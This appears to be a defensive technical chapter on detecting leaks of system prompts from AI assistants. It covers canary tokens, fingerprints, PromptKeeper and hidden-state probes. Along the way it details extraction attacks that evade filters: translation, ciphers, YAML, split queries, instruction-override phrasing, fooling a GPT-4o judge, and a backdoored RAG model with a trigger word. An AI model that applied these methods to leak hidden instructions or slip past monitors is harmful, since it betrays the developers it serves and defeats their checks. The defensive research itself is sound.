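Rebuff uses eight hexadecimal characters by default, which allows about 4.3 billion canaries. In the worst case, where answers are entirely hexadecimal, the same service would get about 230 chance matches a day. Ordinary prose rarely contains eight such characters in a row, but a programming agent's output might. A longer canary would make chance matches less likely and adds almost no overhead.

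A match therefore almost certainly means that the model copied the canary from its input, but the model may not have revealed the instructions too. In *Rebuff*, Pienaar and Anver demonstrate their tool with a query that asks for the "hex token provided above" rather than the prompt. Blocking the answer is still sensible, since the user has shown that the model will give out hidden text. But this is the one request for which a successful answer is sure to contain the canary. Most attackers ask for the instructions, and an answer could reveal those without including the canary.

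### Canary or fingerprint

The table compares the canary with a fingerprint made from the five-word n-grams of the railway's original 20-word prompt.

| Output | Canary found? | Containment score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt with the canary | Yes | 100% |
| Whole prompt without the canary | No | 100% |
| Refund sentence alone | No | 44% |
| Paraphrase without the canary | No | 0% |
| French translation that keeps the canary | Yes | 0% |
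| Canary alone | Yes | 0% |

A single canary at the start of a prompt can't reveal a leak from the middle, so the developer can plant several. Placing one after every 500 words takes about 54 canaries for a 27,000-word prompt, and any verbatim copy of more than 500 consecutive words will include at least one. A shorter excerpt can still fall between two canaries, whereas a fingerprint covers the whole text.

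A canary token can expose a leak that n-gram matching misses because the surrounding words have changed. For example, a random string has no French equivalent, so a model that translates its prompt into French may well copy the string unchanged. The canary fails if the attacker also has the model drop or encode the string.

A filter can easily run both checks, but a canary between the railway's two sentences would interrupt the fingerprint, and a full leak would then match only 12 of the 16 original n-grams. The filter should therefore remove the canary from a copy of the output before calculating the containment score.

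### How often models leave the canary out

To test the tools, Gakh and Bahsi built a document assistant on GPT-3.5, which was already old. The assistant could list and read files, and its short system prompt contained no instruction to keep anything secret.

They started with direct requests for the prompt and kept only those that reliably worked. They then made new versions using four changes, alone or combined: telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, putting a long string of repeated characters before the request, having the answer begin with words of agreement, and replacing letters with similar-looking symbols. After each change, they checked that the attack still worked. This produced 11 classes of 1,000 attacks each, and they added 1,000 harmless queries.

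Vigil's canary check detected none of the 11,000 attacks. Rebuff's detected about 1 per cent in the four classes of attack that asked for words of agreement, and none in the others. The attacks leaked the prompt, but the model left out the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suggest that the model didn't treat the canary as part of its "instructions", or whatever term the attacker used.

Moving the canary between two sentences of the prompt didn't help Vigil, and it helped Rebuff against only a few attacks. Gakh and Bahsi concluded from manual tests that the model read Vigil's punctuation as marking a comment, which programs normally ignore. This explanation is doubtful, because Rebuff's punctuation looks more like web page comment markers than Vigil's does, yet Rebuff did slightly better.

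Their most successful change was to add a line at the end of Rebuff's system prompt. It told the model that the canary was a secret, to be included only if someone asked for the system instructions. Rebuff's canary check then detected 72 per cent of the attacks on average, though the rate varied widely:

| Addition to the direct request | Default | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% |
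| Lookalike symbols | 0% | 42% |
| Repeated characters | 0% | 71% |
| Words of agreement | 1% | 71% |
| Disregarding instructions | 0% | 72% |
| Words of agreement and disregarding instructions | 1% | 94% |
| All four | 1% | 79% |

Even with the added line, the check missed more than half of the plain requests. Some of these misses may not have been leaks, because the added line could have changed how the model responded. Gakh and Bahsi don't give separate figures for answers that leaked the prompt without the canary and answers that leaked nothing.

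They don't give a false-positive rate for the improved check either, but their other figures imply a minimum. Rebuff raises an alarm if any of its four checks does. The whole tool flagged 34 of the 1,000 harmless queries, while the three checks that examine the query flagged 21, 7 and 0. If all these figures come from the same runs, the canary check must have flagged at least six queries that the other three didn't.

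Six matches in 1,000 answers cannot be chance, so the model must have written out the canary itself. Perhaps the added line prompted it to mention the secret, or a harmless question about the assistant's abilities led it to recite its instructions. If one answer in 10,000 is a real leak, as in the earlier example, a false alarm rate of six in 1,000 means about 60 false alarms for every leak.

The Nevan study gives some evidence that a marker can work better when it is part of the instructions. Its system prompt was about the planted code, and many models included the code when they translated or reworded the prompt. But the study counted only answers that contained the code, so it can't show how often models leaked the rest of the prompt without it. The railway could similarly make its canary look like the reference number of its refund rule. It would have to attack its own assistant to find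 out whether the model copies the number along with the rule.

Gakh and Bahsi also suggest searching the output for the system prompt itself, as a fingerprint filter does, though they expect this to take more computation than searching for a canary.

### The three tools as a whole

The comparison included LLM Guard as well as canaries. Most of the other checks examine the user's query before the model answers, so they can stop an attack early but can't detect whether anything has leaked.

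LLM Guard used a classifier, a small language model trained to tell attacks from harmless queries. Vigil raised an alarm if a word pattern or the canary matched, or if its classifier flagged a query that also resembled a known attack. Rebuff used word patterns, similarity to known attacks, the canary and a score from GPT-4o. Gakh and Bahsi also tried their own combination of Vigil's and Rebuff's checks.

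| Tool | Attacks detected | Harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with improvements | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0% |
| Combination | 98.1% | 1.6% |

None of Vigil's result comes from its canary. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but a test of 1,000 harmless queries can only show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Gakh and Bahsi also chose several of the alarm thresholds using the same samples they used to measure performance, so the figures for Vigil, Rebuff and the combination are probably somewhat optimistic.

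Comparing queries with known attacks works well only if the database contains similar examples. In Vigil, this check detected 86 per cent of direct requests, but only 56 per cent when lookalike symbols replaced letters. In Rebuff, adding disguised examples to the database raised detection of such attacks from 72 to almost 100 per cent.

Rebuff's GPT-4o check had a more serious weakness. By adding text to an attack, Gakh and Bahsi got GPT-4o to score a harmless sentence instead, while the assistant still carried out the attack and leaked its prompt. They recommend stripping the query of line breaks and anything that imitates the check's format before GPT-4o scores it.

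Few of the attacks worked on newer models, only about 2 per cent on GPT-4o and 19 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models may also treat canaries differently from GPT-3.5, so a developer can't assume that either the failures or the 72 per cent will apply to them.

None of the three tools is a good choice for a new product. Protect AI no longer maintains Rebuff or LLM Guard. Rebuff's last release was in January 2024, and its code was archived on 16 May 2025, according to Cankurt's *Rebuff*. LLM Guard's code became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived*, by Ben of Grepture, which sells a competing product. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* confirms that the project is archived and says its last release was in May 2025.

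Vigil had no formal archive notice in spring 2025, but Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded no changes to Vigil's code after January 2024. Its creator, Adam Swanda, had told Help Net Security, in the article *Vigil*, that he meant the tool more as a demonstration of what was possible than as something to use directly in production.

Pytector, a Python library, also provides a canary check. Developers don't need any of these tools to use a canary, since generating a random string and searching for it takes only a few lines of code.

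### Tracing a leak to a session

Vigil generates a new canary for each conversation. If the application records which canary belongs to which session, the developer can trace a copy of the prompt found in a public collection back to the session that leaked it. This can reveal the account, time and queries used to extract the prompt, even if the filter missed the leak. It may not identify the attacker, who may have used a throwaway or stolen account.

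Using a new canary for each session also limits what an attacker can do with an old one. If every session used the same string, someone who had seen it once could tell the model to leave it out. They could also publish the string, and anyone who then got the assistant to repeat it would set off a false alarm.

Placing the canary involves a trade-off between early detection and cost. In a streamed answer, a canary at the start of the prompt lets the filter stop a copy before the instructions appear, while the filter may detect one at the end too late. But many model providers charge less for requests that begin with the same text, because they can reuse earlier computation. Putting a different canary at the start of each session's prompt removes most of that saving, which matters for a prompt of thousands of words.

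Attackers can remove a session's canary quite easily. They can extract the prompt in two sessions, compare the copies, and delete the random string, which is the only difference between them. Attackers often compare extractions anyway to check that a prompt is genuine.

The developer could instead vary the wording, for example by writing "approval" in some sessions and "permission" in others. Twenty such word pairs give about a million (2²⁰) versions. These marks are harder to notice in a single copy, but an attacker who compared two copies would find about half of them and could mix the versions to hide the source. The developer would also have to register fingerprints for all the wordings and check that no wording changes how the assistant behaves.

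## Leaks that are paraphrased, translated, encoded or split up

Fingerprints work only if the model copies the prompt's wording, and canary tokens only if it copies the token. An attacker can often get the same information in other words, another language or a code. In 2023, a filter that blocked any run of five words from the prompt stopped every plain extraction attempt on three models, but attackers who had the model disguise its output still extracted 68 to 80 per cent of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B. Some researchers have concluded that no output filter can prevent extraction. Probably no filter can stop every leak, but one can still make leaks rarer and harder to obtain.

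### What happens to the text

A paraphrase can reveal the same facts in different words. "A supervisor must agree to any refund over 50 pounds" contains everything in the railway's refund rule, but shares no three consecutive words with the original. Matching shorter n-grams would therefore not help much, and it would flag more legitimate answers.

Translation replaces almost every word. A French version of the railway's prompt would keep "Ada", "Northwind Rail" and "50", which is too little for a five-word match. In Japanese, even the names might appear in a different script.

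Inserting a symbol such as an asterisk after every word leaves the words intact, but no two words of the prompt are adjacent. A filter that removes punctuation before matching will undo this, but it won't remove a digit or an extra word inserted in the same position.

An encoding replaces the characters according to a rule. A Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "refund" into "uhixqg". Base64, which programs use to send data as letters, digits and a few symbols, also removes the spaces between words.

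Data formats such as JSON and YAML arrange information under labels for a program to read. Their effect on matching depends on how the model fills them in. If it puts the whole prompt under one label, all the n-grams remain intact, but if it makes separate fields for the assistant's name, its employer and the refund limit, the output may contain no run of five words from the prompt.

An attacker can also collect the prompt in small pieces. An answer that contains only four consecutive words of the prompt has no five-word n-gram to match, and five such answers cover all 20 words of the railway's prompt. Larger pieces can pass too if the filter uses a threshold. The prompt's first sentence scores 31 per cent, so a filter with a threshold of 40 per cent would let it through.

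The table shows the containment scores for five-word n-grams after the filter has removed punctuation.

| Altered output | Containment score |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0% |
| French translation | 0% |
| Asterisk after every word | 100% |
| Digit after every word | 0% |
| Caesar cipher | 0% |
| Whole prompt under one YAML label | 100% |
| Separate YAML fields for each fact | 0% |
| Four words per answer | 0% for each answer |

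### The five-word filter in 2023

After the five-word filter stopped their original attack on Vicuna 1.5 (13B), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Zhang and colleagues tested two altered versions on three other models. One version had the model put a special symbol between words, and the other had it apply a Caesar cipher. The attacker then removed the symbols or deciphered the text, and an attempt succeeded if the result had an LCS recall of at least 90 per cent. Each cell below gives the original attack's success rate without a filter, then the altered attack's success rate with one.

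| Model | Machine-written instructions | ChatGPT conversations | Role descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.6% → 0.0% | 72.4% → 0.2% | 77.8% → 0.0% |
| Vicuna 1.3, 33B | 97.8% → 34.8% | 85.4% → 24.4% | 97.4% → 46.4% |
| Llama-2-chat, 70B | 99.8% → 79.8% | 91.8% → 69.2% | 94.1% → 68.0% |

The average for Vicuna was 35.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attributed the differences to how well each model could follow instructions to alter its output. Alpaca mostly couldn't, so the filter protected it almost perfectly. The researchers expected filters to become less useful as models improved, and noted that GPT-4 could already write Base64. However, three models from different families are weak evidence of a trend, because they differ in training as well as size.

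Most of the successful attacks used inserted symbols, since none of the three models could apply the cipher reliably. The filter evidently didn't remove the symbols before matching, or the words would have been adjacent again. A filter that strips punctuation would probably have stopped many of these attacks, at least until the attacker switched to inserting something else. The filter that failed was very simple and few products still use the models tested, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a more careful filter would do today.

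### Adding a request for another language

*PSM* repeated the test on newer models in 2025, again with a five-word filter. It used the 59 Raccoon templates in their original form, and then with an added request to answer in a particular language. These are the judging model's results for the 30 application-style prompts:

| Model | Original, no filter | Original, filter | Other language, no filter | Other language, filter |
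|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 3% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 18% | 35% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 5% | 17% | 11% |

On GPT-4.1-mini, the filter stopped about 95 per cent of the leaks from the original templates but only about a fifth of those from the multilingual ones. Some of the answers it stopped may have included English passages from the prompt. The result was similar on a second set of 30 shorter prompts, where GPT-4.1-mini leaked 1 per cent of the time under the original attacks and 29 per cent under the multilingual ones.

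GPT-5-mini fairly often leaked its system prompt past the filter even without the language request. It rarely copied the prompt word for word, as with the polite requests in the same study. It seems to reword its prompt by default, so attackers can get past a word-matching filter without trying to.

### Requests for structured formats

*Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* compared 13 formats for extracting system prompts in 2026. Some were character encodings or symbol systems, such as Base64 and Morse code, and others were data formats, configuration files or system logs. The study first checked that a model could produce a format correctly, then asked for the system prompt in that format. A judging model counted any disclosure as a leak, including fragments and paraphrases.

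The table gives the average over seven models for some of the formats. "Hardened" means a reasoning model had rewritten the prompt's confidentiality instruction as explicit rules.

| Requested format | Original prompts | Hardened prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TOML (configuration files) | 77% | 30% |
| YAML | 75% | 37% |
| JSON | 53% | 17% |
| Leetspeak (digits for letters) | 44% | 12% |
| ROT13 (a Caesar cipher) | 23% | 7% |
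| Base64 | 13% | 1% |
| Morse code | 11% | 2% |

The models had refused direct requests for their system prompts, but the study suggests that they treated a request for the same prompts in YAML as a formatting task. Adding a single word to the TOML request made it noticeably more successful. Hardening helped most models considerably but did little for Llama-3-8B.

The exact figures may be unreliable, because the study describes a benchmark of 46 prompts but reports percentages for three of the models that fit totals of 29, 30 and 34. The study also excluded models that reason before answering, so the results may not apply to many current products.

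The study used no output filter, so it measures only what the models disclosed. The results are still mildly encouraging for filters, since the models disclosed least in the encodings that hide words best and most in data formats that can leave whole sentences intact. We can't tell how many of the YAML leaks a filter would have caught, because the judge also counted paraphrases and fragments.

### The same problem with retrieved documents

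Attackers may also want to extract the documents that an application retrieves for its model. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, tested a filter on a medical question-answering system. They had trained a backdoor into its model, Gemma-2B-IT, so that it reproduced retrieved documents when a query contained a trigger word. One version copied the documents and another paraphrased them.

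The filter compared the named entities in an answer, such as drugs and diseases, with those in the source, and blocked the answer if more than 95 per cent of them overlapped. This reduced the success rate from 97 per cent to zero for verbatim extraction, but only from 65.4 to 43 per cent for paraphrased extraction.

The filter probably did better here than word matching would have, because a paraphrase of a medical text tends to keep the technical terms. A lower threshold might have caught more leaks, but legitimate answers also contain many of these terms, since the system is meant to answer questions from the same documents. An instruction not to repeat the documents made very little difference to either attack.

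### The argument that no filter is enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could in principle get around any output filter. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. The model can make a reversible change to its output.
2. The attacker can undo that change.
3. The filter can't anticipate every possible change.

If all three hold, there will always be some altered version of the prompt that the filter lets through and the attacker can read.

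*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal version of this argument. The paper is about filters that judge the meaning of outputs, mainly to block harmful content, but the reasoning also applies to system prompts. If y is a forbidden output and g is a change the user knows how to reverse, then g(y) reveals as much as y, so the filter should forbid g(y) too.

For any harmless output z, some reversible change turns y into z. The filter can't determine which changes the user can reverse, so it can't rule out that z is a disguised copy of y. A filter that must block every disguised copy would have to block z and, by the same reasoning, every other output, so it can permit either everything or nothing.

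The proof is valid, but it sets a very high standard. There is a rule that turns the railway's prompt into "Your train leaves at nine", but an attacker who doesn't know the prompt can't describe that rule to the model. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker in practice needs a method that works on unknown text, such as a cipher. A simple cipher's output doesn't look much like a reply about trains, so a filter has a good chance of detecting it, even if it can't reliably work out what the text means.

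The proof also assumes that the filter sees only the output. The user's message usually contains the instruction to change the text, so a filter that also reads the message has much more information. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such filters, but reply that a user can describe the change as a computer program. No general method can determine what every possible program does, which follows from Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. A cautious filter could still refuse messages that contain unfamiliar programs, but this would block far more legitimate requests to a programming assistant than to a booking assistant.

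### Whether the model will make the change

A model that cannot alter its output as instructed is harder to attack in this way, as Alpaca's results in 2023 show. Current models have largely lost that protection because they translate and reformat text well. They may still make mistakes when encoding long texts letter by letter, but an agent that can run code can have a program do the encoding.

The model must also be willing to alter the text it leaks, and this part of the premise is weaker. Under the multilingual attacks in *PSM*, the optimised shield at the end of the prompt kept leaks to between 3 and 9 per cent on the application-style prompts, compared with 11 to 48 per cent for the filter. The shield worked better on altered leaks because it acts before the model writes anything. The study didn't test the shield and filter together, though they would probably complement each other.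 A refusal is never certain, so an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed.

### Whether the attacker can undo it

Ciphers and inserted symbols are easy to reverse if the model applied them correctly. A mistake in a Caesar cipher spoils one letter, which a reader can usually correct from the context, but a missing character in Base64 can scramble everything after it.

Translations and paraphrases can't be reversed exactly, because several English sentences can have the same French translation. This matters little to someone who wants to copy the product. The railway's competitor, for example, needs to know that refunds above 50 pounds require approval, but doesn't need the original wording.

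Passwords and keys must be copied exactly, but translation usually leaves them unchanged, as it would a canary token. In Serpa and colleagues' study, 170 of the 300 successful attacks switched to a language other than English. A filter that searched for the planted code, ignoring capitals, could have blocked all of those answers, though it would have missed the translated instructions around the code. To get past such a filter, the attacker would have to disguise the code too, and a single mistake could then make the code useless. Repeating the attack and comparing the results would help the attacker find such mistakes.

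### Normalising and decoding before matching

According to the third premise, the filter can't anticipate every change, but it can anticipate many. It also has an advantage over a general harmful-content filter, because the exact text it has to protect is known.

Besides removing punctuation, normalisation can join letters that the model has spaced out and replace lookalike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" used in place of a Latin "a". A Caesar cipher has only 25 possible shifts in the English alphabet, so a program can try them all. It can also decode anything that looks like Base64 or Morse code. These steps take little computation, and every filter should include the common ones.

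To catch leaks with inserted words, the filter can compute the longest common subsequence (LCS) instead of matching n-grams. Adding an extra word after every word of the railway's prompt reduces the containment score to zero but leaves LCS recall at 100 per cent. However, LCS raises more false alarms on long, harmless answers.

Combinations of changes are the main difficulty. Suppose a filter can undo 100 changes and takes one millisecond to check each result. Checking for one change takes a tenth of a second. Checking for two in succession means trying 10,000 combinations, which takes ten seconds, and checking for three means trying a million, which takes almost 17 minutes. The attacker only has to add one more instruction for each extra change. A filter can save time by skipping combinations that make no sense for a given output, but it will never cover them all.

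Each additional step also makes extraction harder for the attacker, because the model may make a mistake or refuse. A filter that handles the easy changes therefore forces attackers to use less reliable ones.

### Translating the answer back

A filter could translate every answer into English before comparing it with the prompt. But the translation may not restore the original wording. Suppose the assistant reveals its refund rule in French, and the filter translates it back as follows:

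> Never offer refunds of more than 50 pounds without the agreement of a supervisor.

This has no five-word run in common with the original, but its LCS recall is 73 per cent, because eight of the rule's 11 words appear in the right order. The honest answer "Northwind cannot pay refunds above 50 pounds without approval from a supervisor" scores higher, at 82 per cent. A threshold low enough to catch the translated leak would also block the honest answer, unless the developer had excluded the public refund rule from the comparison.

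The developer could also register translations of the prompt in advance, but the model may translate it into French, for example, using different words from the registered version. The developer would also need a separate fingerprint for every language the model can write, because an attacker could use any language the developer missed.

Translation is more useful as a first step before comparing meaning. Comparing meaning can catch paraphrases but makes its own errors. A defence can also look inside the model. *NeuroFilter* (2026) did this and could still detect malicious requests when the answer was in a simple letter cipher.

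### Restricting what the model can output

A service can block any output it can't check for leaks, rather than trying to decode every answer. An assistant for English-speaking rail passengers rarely needs to output Base64, YAML or Finnish. A translation service or programming assistant can't use these restrictions because its customers ask for such outputs.

The strictest version allows only replies that the developer has approved in advance. No prompt text can then appear in an answer, but the choice of reply can still carry information. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case with only two permitted replies. If an attacker can make the model choose between them according to one binary digit of the secret text, each answer reveals that digit, and the attacker can assemble the whole text over many conversations.

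With M permitted replies, one answer carries at most log₂ M bits. An attacker who wants B bits therefore needs at least

B / log₂ M

answers. The railway's prompt has 125 characters, or 1,000 bits at eight bits per character. That takes 1,000 answers with two permitted replies, but only about 100 with 1,000 permitted replies, since each then carries almost ten bits. Compressing the text would reduce both numbers.

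This attack requires the model to follow a complicated instruction correctly every time. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with it but later models to manage. The attack takes much more work than asking for a translation, so restricting replies is still a strong defence where the product allows it.

### Limiting the number of queries

A limit on queries affects both bit-by-bit extraction and ordinary trial and error. If each altered request independently has a 1 in 20 chance of working, an attacker has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an over 99 per cent chance in 100.

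Query limits protect a long prompt from this kind of attack much better than they protect a short secret such as a password. Extracting a 27,000-word prompt, which has about 160,000 characters, one bit at a time would take roughly 1.3 million answers. A 16-character code would take only 128, or 13 if each answer carries ten bits.

Limits on a single account or session don't stop someone who uses several. Defences that look for suspicious patterns across a conversation have the same weakness. The one in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, for example, doesn't cover attackers who work together through different accounts.

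If an attack stays within one conversation, the filter can join the assistant's answers before matching. This catches a prompt that the model reveals four words at a time, if the filter can ignore the other text in the answers. Ignoring that text is harder when the attacker asks ordinary questions between the pieces.

### How much trouble a filter causes

These results support the view that no output filter can guarantee that nothing leaks and still leave the model useful, but that a filter can be worth having without that guarantee.

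The filter's benefit depends on the attacker. In *PSM*, the five-word filter reduced leaks from GPT-4.1-mini from 59 to 3 per cent against the original templates, so it would stop most people who copy a well-known query from the internet. An attacker who knows about the filter can add a few words asking for a reply in another language. Normalising, decoding and restricting the output would make evasion harder, though none of these studies measured by how much.

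A developer can test the filter with requests for altered copies of the prompt as well as exact ones, and judge whether the answers reveal the prompt's meaning. Testing only with requests for exact copies is likely to give the same misleading result of zero that Zhang and colleagues got before they changed their attack.

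## Detecting leaks by meaning, probability or internal state

A filter that matches wording misses the railway's refund rule if the assistant rephrases it or gives it in French. Other detectors compare the meaning of the answer with that of the prompt, measure how confidently the model chose its words, read the model's internal state before it answers, or look for patterns in the user's queries. These methods catch many leaks that fingerprints miss, but they can also flag harmless answers. Real leaks are so rare in ordinary use that a detector flagging 5 per cent of harmless answers would block hundreds of them for every leak it stops.

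### Comparing meanings

The semantic similarity score that researchers use to measure leaks can also be used to block any answer whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the system prompt's. This filter can catch a paraphrase of the refund rule, but it may also block legitimate answers about refunds.

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, measured how similar leaks and harmless answers can be. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B with 79 system prompts from the GPT Store and scored how closely the outputs matched the true prompts, on a scale from −100 to 100. The undefended model's outputs averaged 91. When they removed the system prompt, so that the model had nothing to leak, the outputs still averaged 73.

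Similarity scores can make a refusal look like a leak. When Yang and colleagues tested their AREA defence, a judging model detected almost no leakage from Llama-2 or Mistral, yet the outputs had an average similarity of about 0.4 to the prompts. The two models often explained why they were refusing, and these explanations resembled the prompt. Llama-3.1 refused more briefly and scored only 0.13.

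An embedding filter can also miss translated leaks. Jiang and colleagues tested one whose embedding model was trained mainly on English text. The model gave French translations of the prompt very different vectors from the English original, so the filter let them through. A multilingual model should handle translations better.

Long answers are also a problem because a single vector has to represent the whole text. If the railway's 20-word prompt appears in the middle of a long story about a train journey, the vector will mostly reflect the story. The filter could score each paragraph separately, but a harmless answer would then have several chances to exceed the threshold.

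### How confidently the model chose its words

PromptKeeper, the defence that Jiang and colleagues propose, detects leaks from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, without comparing the answer with the prompt. When a model copies text from its input, it usually gives the next token a probability close to 1, whereas a fresh answer could continue in many ways. A translated prompt may also get fairly high probabilities, since the original largely determines what comes next.

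PromptKeeper summarises these probabilities as the mean log-likelihood:

M = (1/n) Σ_i log Pr[r_i | p, q, r_1, …, r_{i−1}]

Here r_i is the i-th of the answer's n tokens, p is the system prompt and q is the user's query. If every token had a probability of 0.9, M would be about −0.1. At 0.4, it would be about −0.9.

The program then chooses between two hypotheses about the answer r:

H_0: I(r; p) > 0

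H_1: I(r; p) = 0

I is the mutual information, which measures how much the answer reveals about the prompt. H_0 therefore means that the answer leaks something, and H_1 means that it leaks nothing.

To tell them apart, the developer collects two sets of sample answers in advance. For H_1, the model answers a general question without the system prompt. For H_0, it has the system prompt and receives a query intended to make it reveal the prompt in several languages. The developer calculates M for each answer and fits a bell curve to each set. When the live model produces an answer, PromptKeeper compares the heights of the two curves at that answer's M:

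Λ = g_leak(M) / g_zero(M)

A high ratio indicates a leak. PromptKeeper lets the answer through only if Λ is below a cut-off c, which the developer chooses so that

Pr[Λ < c | H_0] = α

In most of the tests, α was 0.05, so the program should miss about 5 per cent of leaks. Jiang and colleagues call this the false-positive rate because they start by assuming a leak, and a "positive" result means that the answer appears safe. Most researchers working on leak detection use the term for the opposite mistake, flagging a harmless answer. PromptKeeper's 5 per cent does not measure how often that happens, which depends on how much the two curves overlap.

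Taken literally, H_0 also covers almost every useful answer. If the railway's assistant tells a customer that refunds above 50 pounds need approval, the answer depends on the prompt and reveals part of it. Jiang and colleagues accept that zero leakage isn't a practical goal and use it only as a reference point. Since the samples for H_0 are meant to be recitations of the prompt, the program's task in practice is to separate recitations from answers given without the prompt, and good answers that follow the prompt lie somewhere in between.

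### What a blocked answer gives away

If PromptKeeper simply blocked suspected leaks, attackers could use it to test guesses about the system prompt, as they can with a fingerprint filter that has a low threshold. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an e-mail assistant whose system prompt limited drafts to 100 words. They configured PromptKeeper to return nothing when it detected a leak, then had the assistant repeat a sentence stating its word limit, trying different numbers between 20 and 200. The assistant repeated the sentence when the number was far from 100, but returned nothing when it was close. This happened at every value of α they tried.

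An attacker needs few queries to exploit this. Suppose the service blocks any guess within 10 words of the true limit. Ten guesses, spaced 20 apart, would then locate any limit between 20 and 200 to within 10 words. A few more would show where the blocking starts and stops, and the true limit is halfway between those two points. The same approach could reveal the railway's refund limit.

PromptKeeper doesn't match words, so unlike a fingerprint filter, it can't ignore words that the user typed. Instead, it replaces a suspected leak with a new answer that the model generates using a dummy system prompt. The dummy has the same length and language as the real prompt but contains only general instructions for a chatbot. In the e-mail test, the model with the dummy prompt also repeated the attacker's sentence, so the correct guess no longer stood out.

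This solves the problem in the one case they tested, but regenerated answers may still be recognisable. The railway's dummy prompt wouldn't contain the name Ada. An attacker could ask the assistant to repeat a guess and then give its own name, and an answer without "Ada" would suggest that the guess had triggered the detector. Generating a second answer also takes time, which an attacker could measure. The service could hide the delay by making every answer equally slow, but customers would notice.

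With streamed answers, PromptKeeper can check the text as it is generated and switch to the dummy prompt partway through. This avoids restarting the answer, but it can't retract text the user has already received.

### PromptKeeper in two very different tests

Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper against two kinds of attack. One used 16 queries that openly asked for the prompt, six of which asked for it in translation. The other used only ordinary questions, such as what the assistant could do and when it would be useful. A separately trained model then tried to reconstruct the prompt from 64 short answers, none of which had to quote it.

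The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B with the GPT Store prompts. Similarity scores can range from −100 to 100, and word overlap from 0 to 100.

| Defence | Similarity, direct attacks | Word overlap, direct attacks | Similarity, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 56.3 | 90.9 |
| Secrecy instruction | 90.0 | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| Rewriting suspicious queries | 89.3 | 48.8 | 90.9 |
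| Embedding filter | 78.7 | 25.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 13.2 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt in the input | 73.2 | 12.6 | 83.0 |

PromptKeeper leaked hardly more under direct attack than a model with no system prompt. It also protected the prompt better than the other defences when attackers tried to reconstruct it from answers to ordinary questions. To do this, it presumably replaced some answers in which the assistant described its own purpose, which a customer needs when asking what a booking assistant can do. GPT-4 still rated the answers favourably for following the system prompt, and PromptKeeper balanced obedience and leakage better than the alternatives.

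Yang and colleagues found a much worse balance on their LeakBench benchmark. Each cell below gives two scores on a scale of 1 to 10, the first with only a secrecy instruction and the second with PromptKeeper.

| Model | Leakage | Usefulness | Match with undefended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.73 → 2.58 | 7.29 → 3.99 | 6.61 → 4.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.14 → 5.85 | 7.64 → 5.57 | 7.32 → 5.82 |
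| Mistral-7B | 5.76 → 2.53 | 6.64 → 4.45 | 7.13 → 4.73 |

PromptKeeper reduced leakage considerably on two of the three models, but made answers much less useful on all three. According to Yang and colleagues, PromptKeeper relies on harmless answers having similar likelihoods, but the likelihoods of answers to LeakBench's open-ended tasks vary widely. Many harmless answers therefore look like leaks.

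If the two bell curves have the same width and their centres are four standard deviations apart, a cut-off that catches 95 per cent of leaks flags about 1 per cent of harmless answers. If answers to real customers vary twice as much as the samples, that share rises to about 12 per cent. The model then answers the customers whose answers were flagged again without the real prompt, so the railway's assistant might no longer know its refund limit.

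This explanation doesn't account for the weak protection on Llama-3.1, which leaked so little in the original tests. One possible reason is that the original attacks were more like the query used to collect sample leaks, since both relied heavily on recitation and translation. LeakBench's attacks are more varied.

PromptKeeper is harder to deploy than a fingerprint filter. It requires detailed token probabilities, which developers can get from a model they run themselves but often not from a commercial API. It also needs sample answers for each system prompt. An application with a few fixed templates can prepare these in advance, but one whose prompt changes with every query would need new samples each time.

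### Reading the model's state before it answers

A detector that predicts a leak before the model answers never has to retract text from a user's screen. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *I've Decided to Leak* with a probe, a very simple classifier that takes numbers from inside the model as input.

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, which is a vector of numbers, for every token. The probe reads hidden states for the last token of the input, after the model has processed the whole query but before it has written anything. It multiplies each number in the resulting vector h by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

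ŷ = σ(Wh + b)

W holds the weights, b is a constant, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A ŷ near 1 means the model will probably leak its prompt.

To train the probe, Dong and colleagues combined 212 role descriptions with 44 attack queries from the Raccoon benchmark, which gave 9,328 cases. For each case, they had the model answer once by always taking the most likely token and 16 times with random sampling. They counted a case as a leak if any answer revealed the main content of the prompt, including in translation or code. By this measure, GPT-4o leaked in 37 per cent of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 66 per cent.

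Random sampling exposed 1,444 to 1,780 more leaks per model than the single answers did. Part of this increase comes from the 16 extra chances to leak, which an attacker would also get by repeating a query.

AUROC measures the probe's accuracy as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen leaking case above a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1. About a fifth of the prompts and a fifth of the attacks were kept out of training to test how well the probe handled new ones.

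| Model | Familiar prompts and attacks | New prompts | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.928 |
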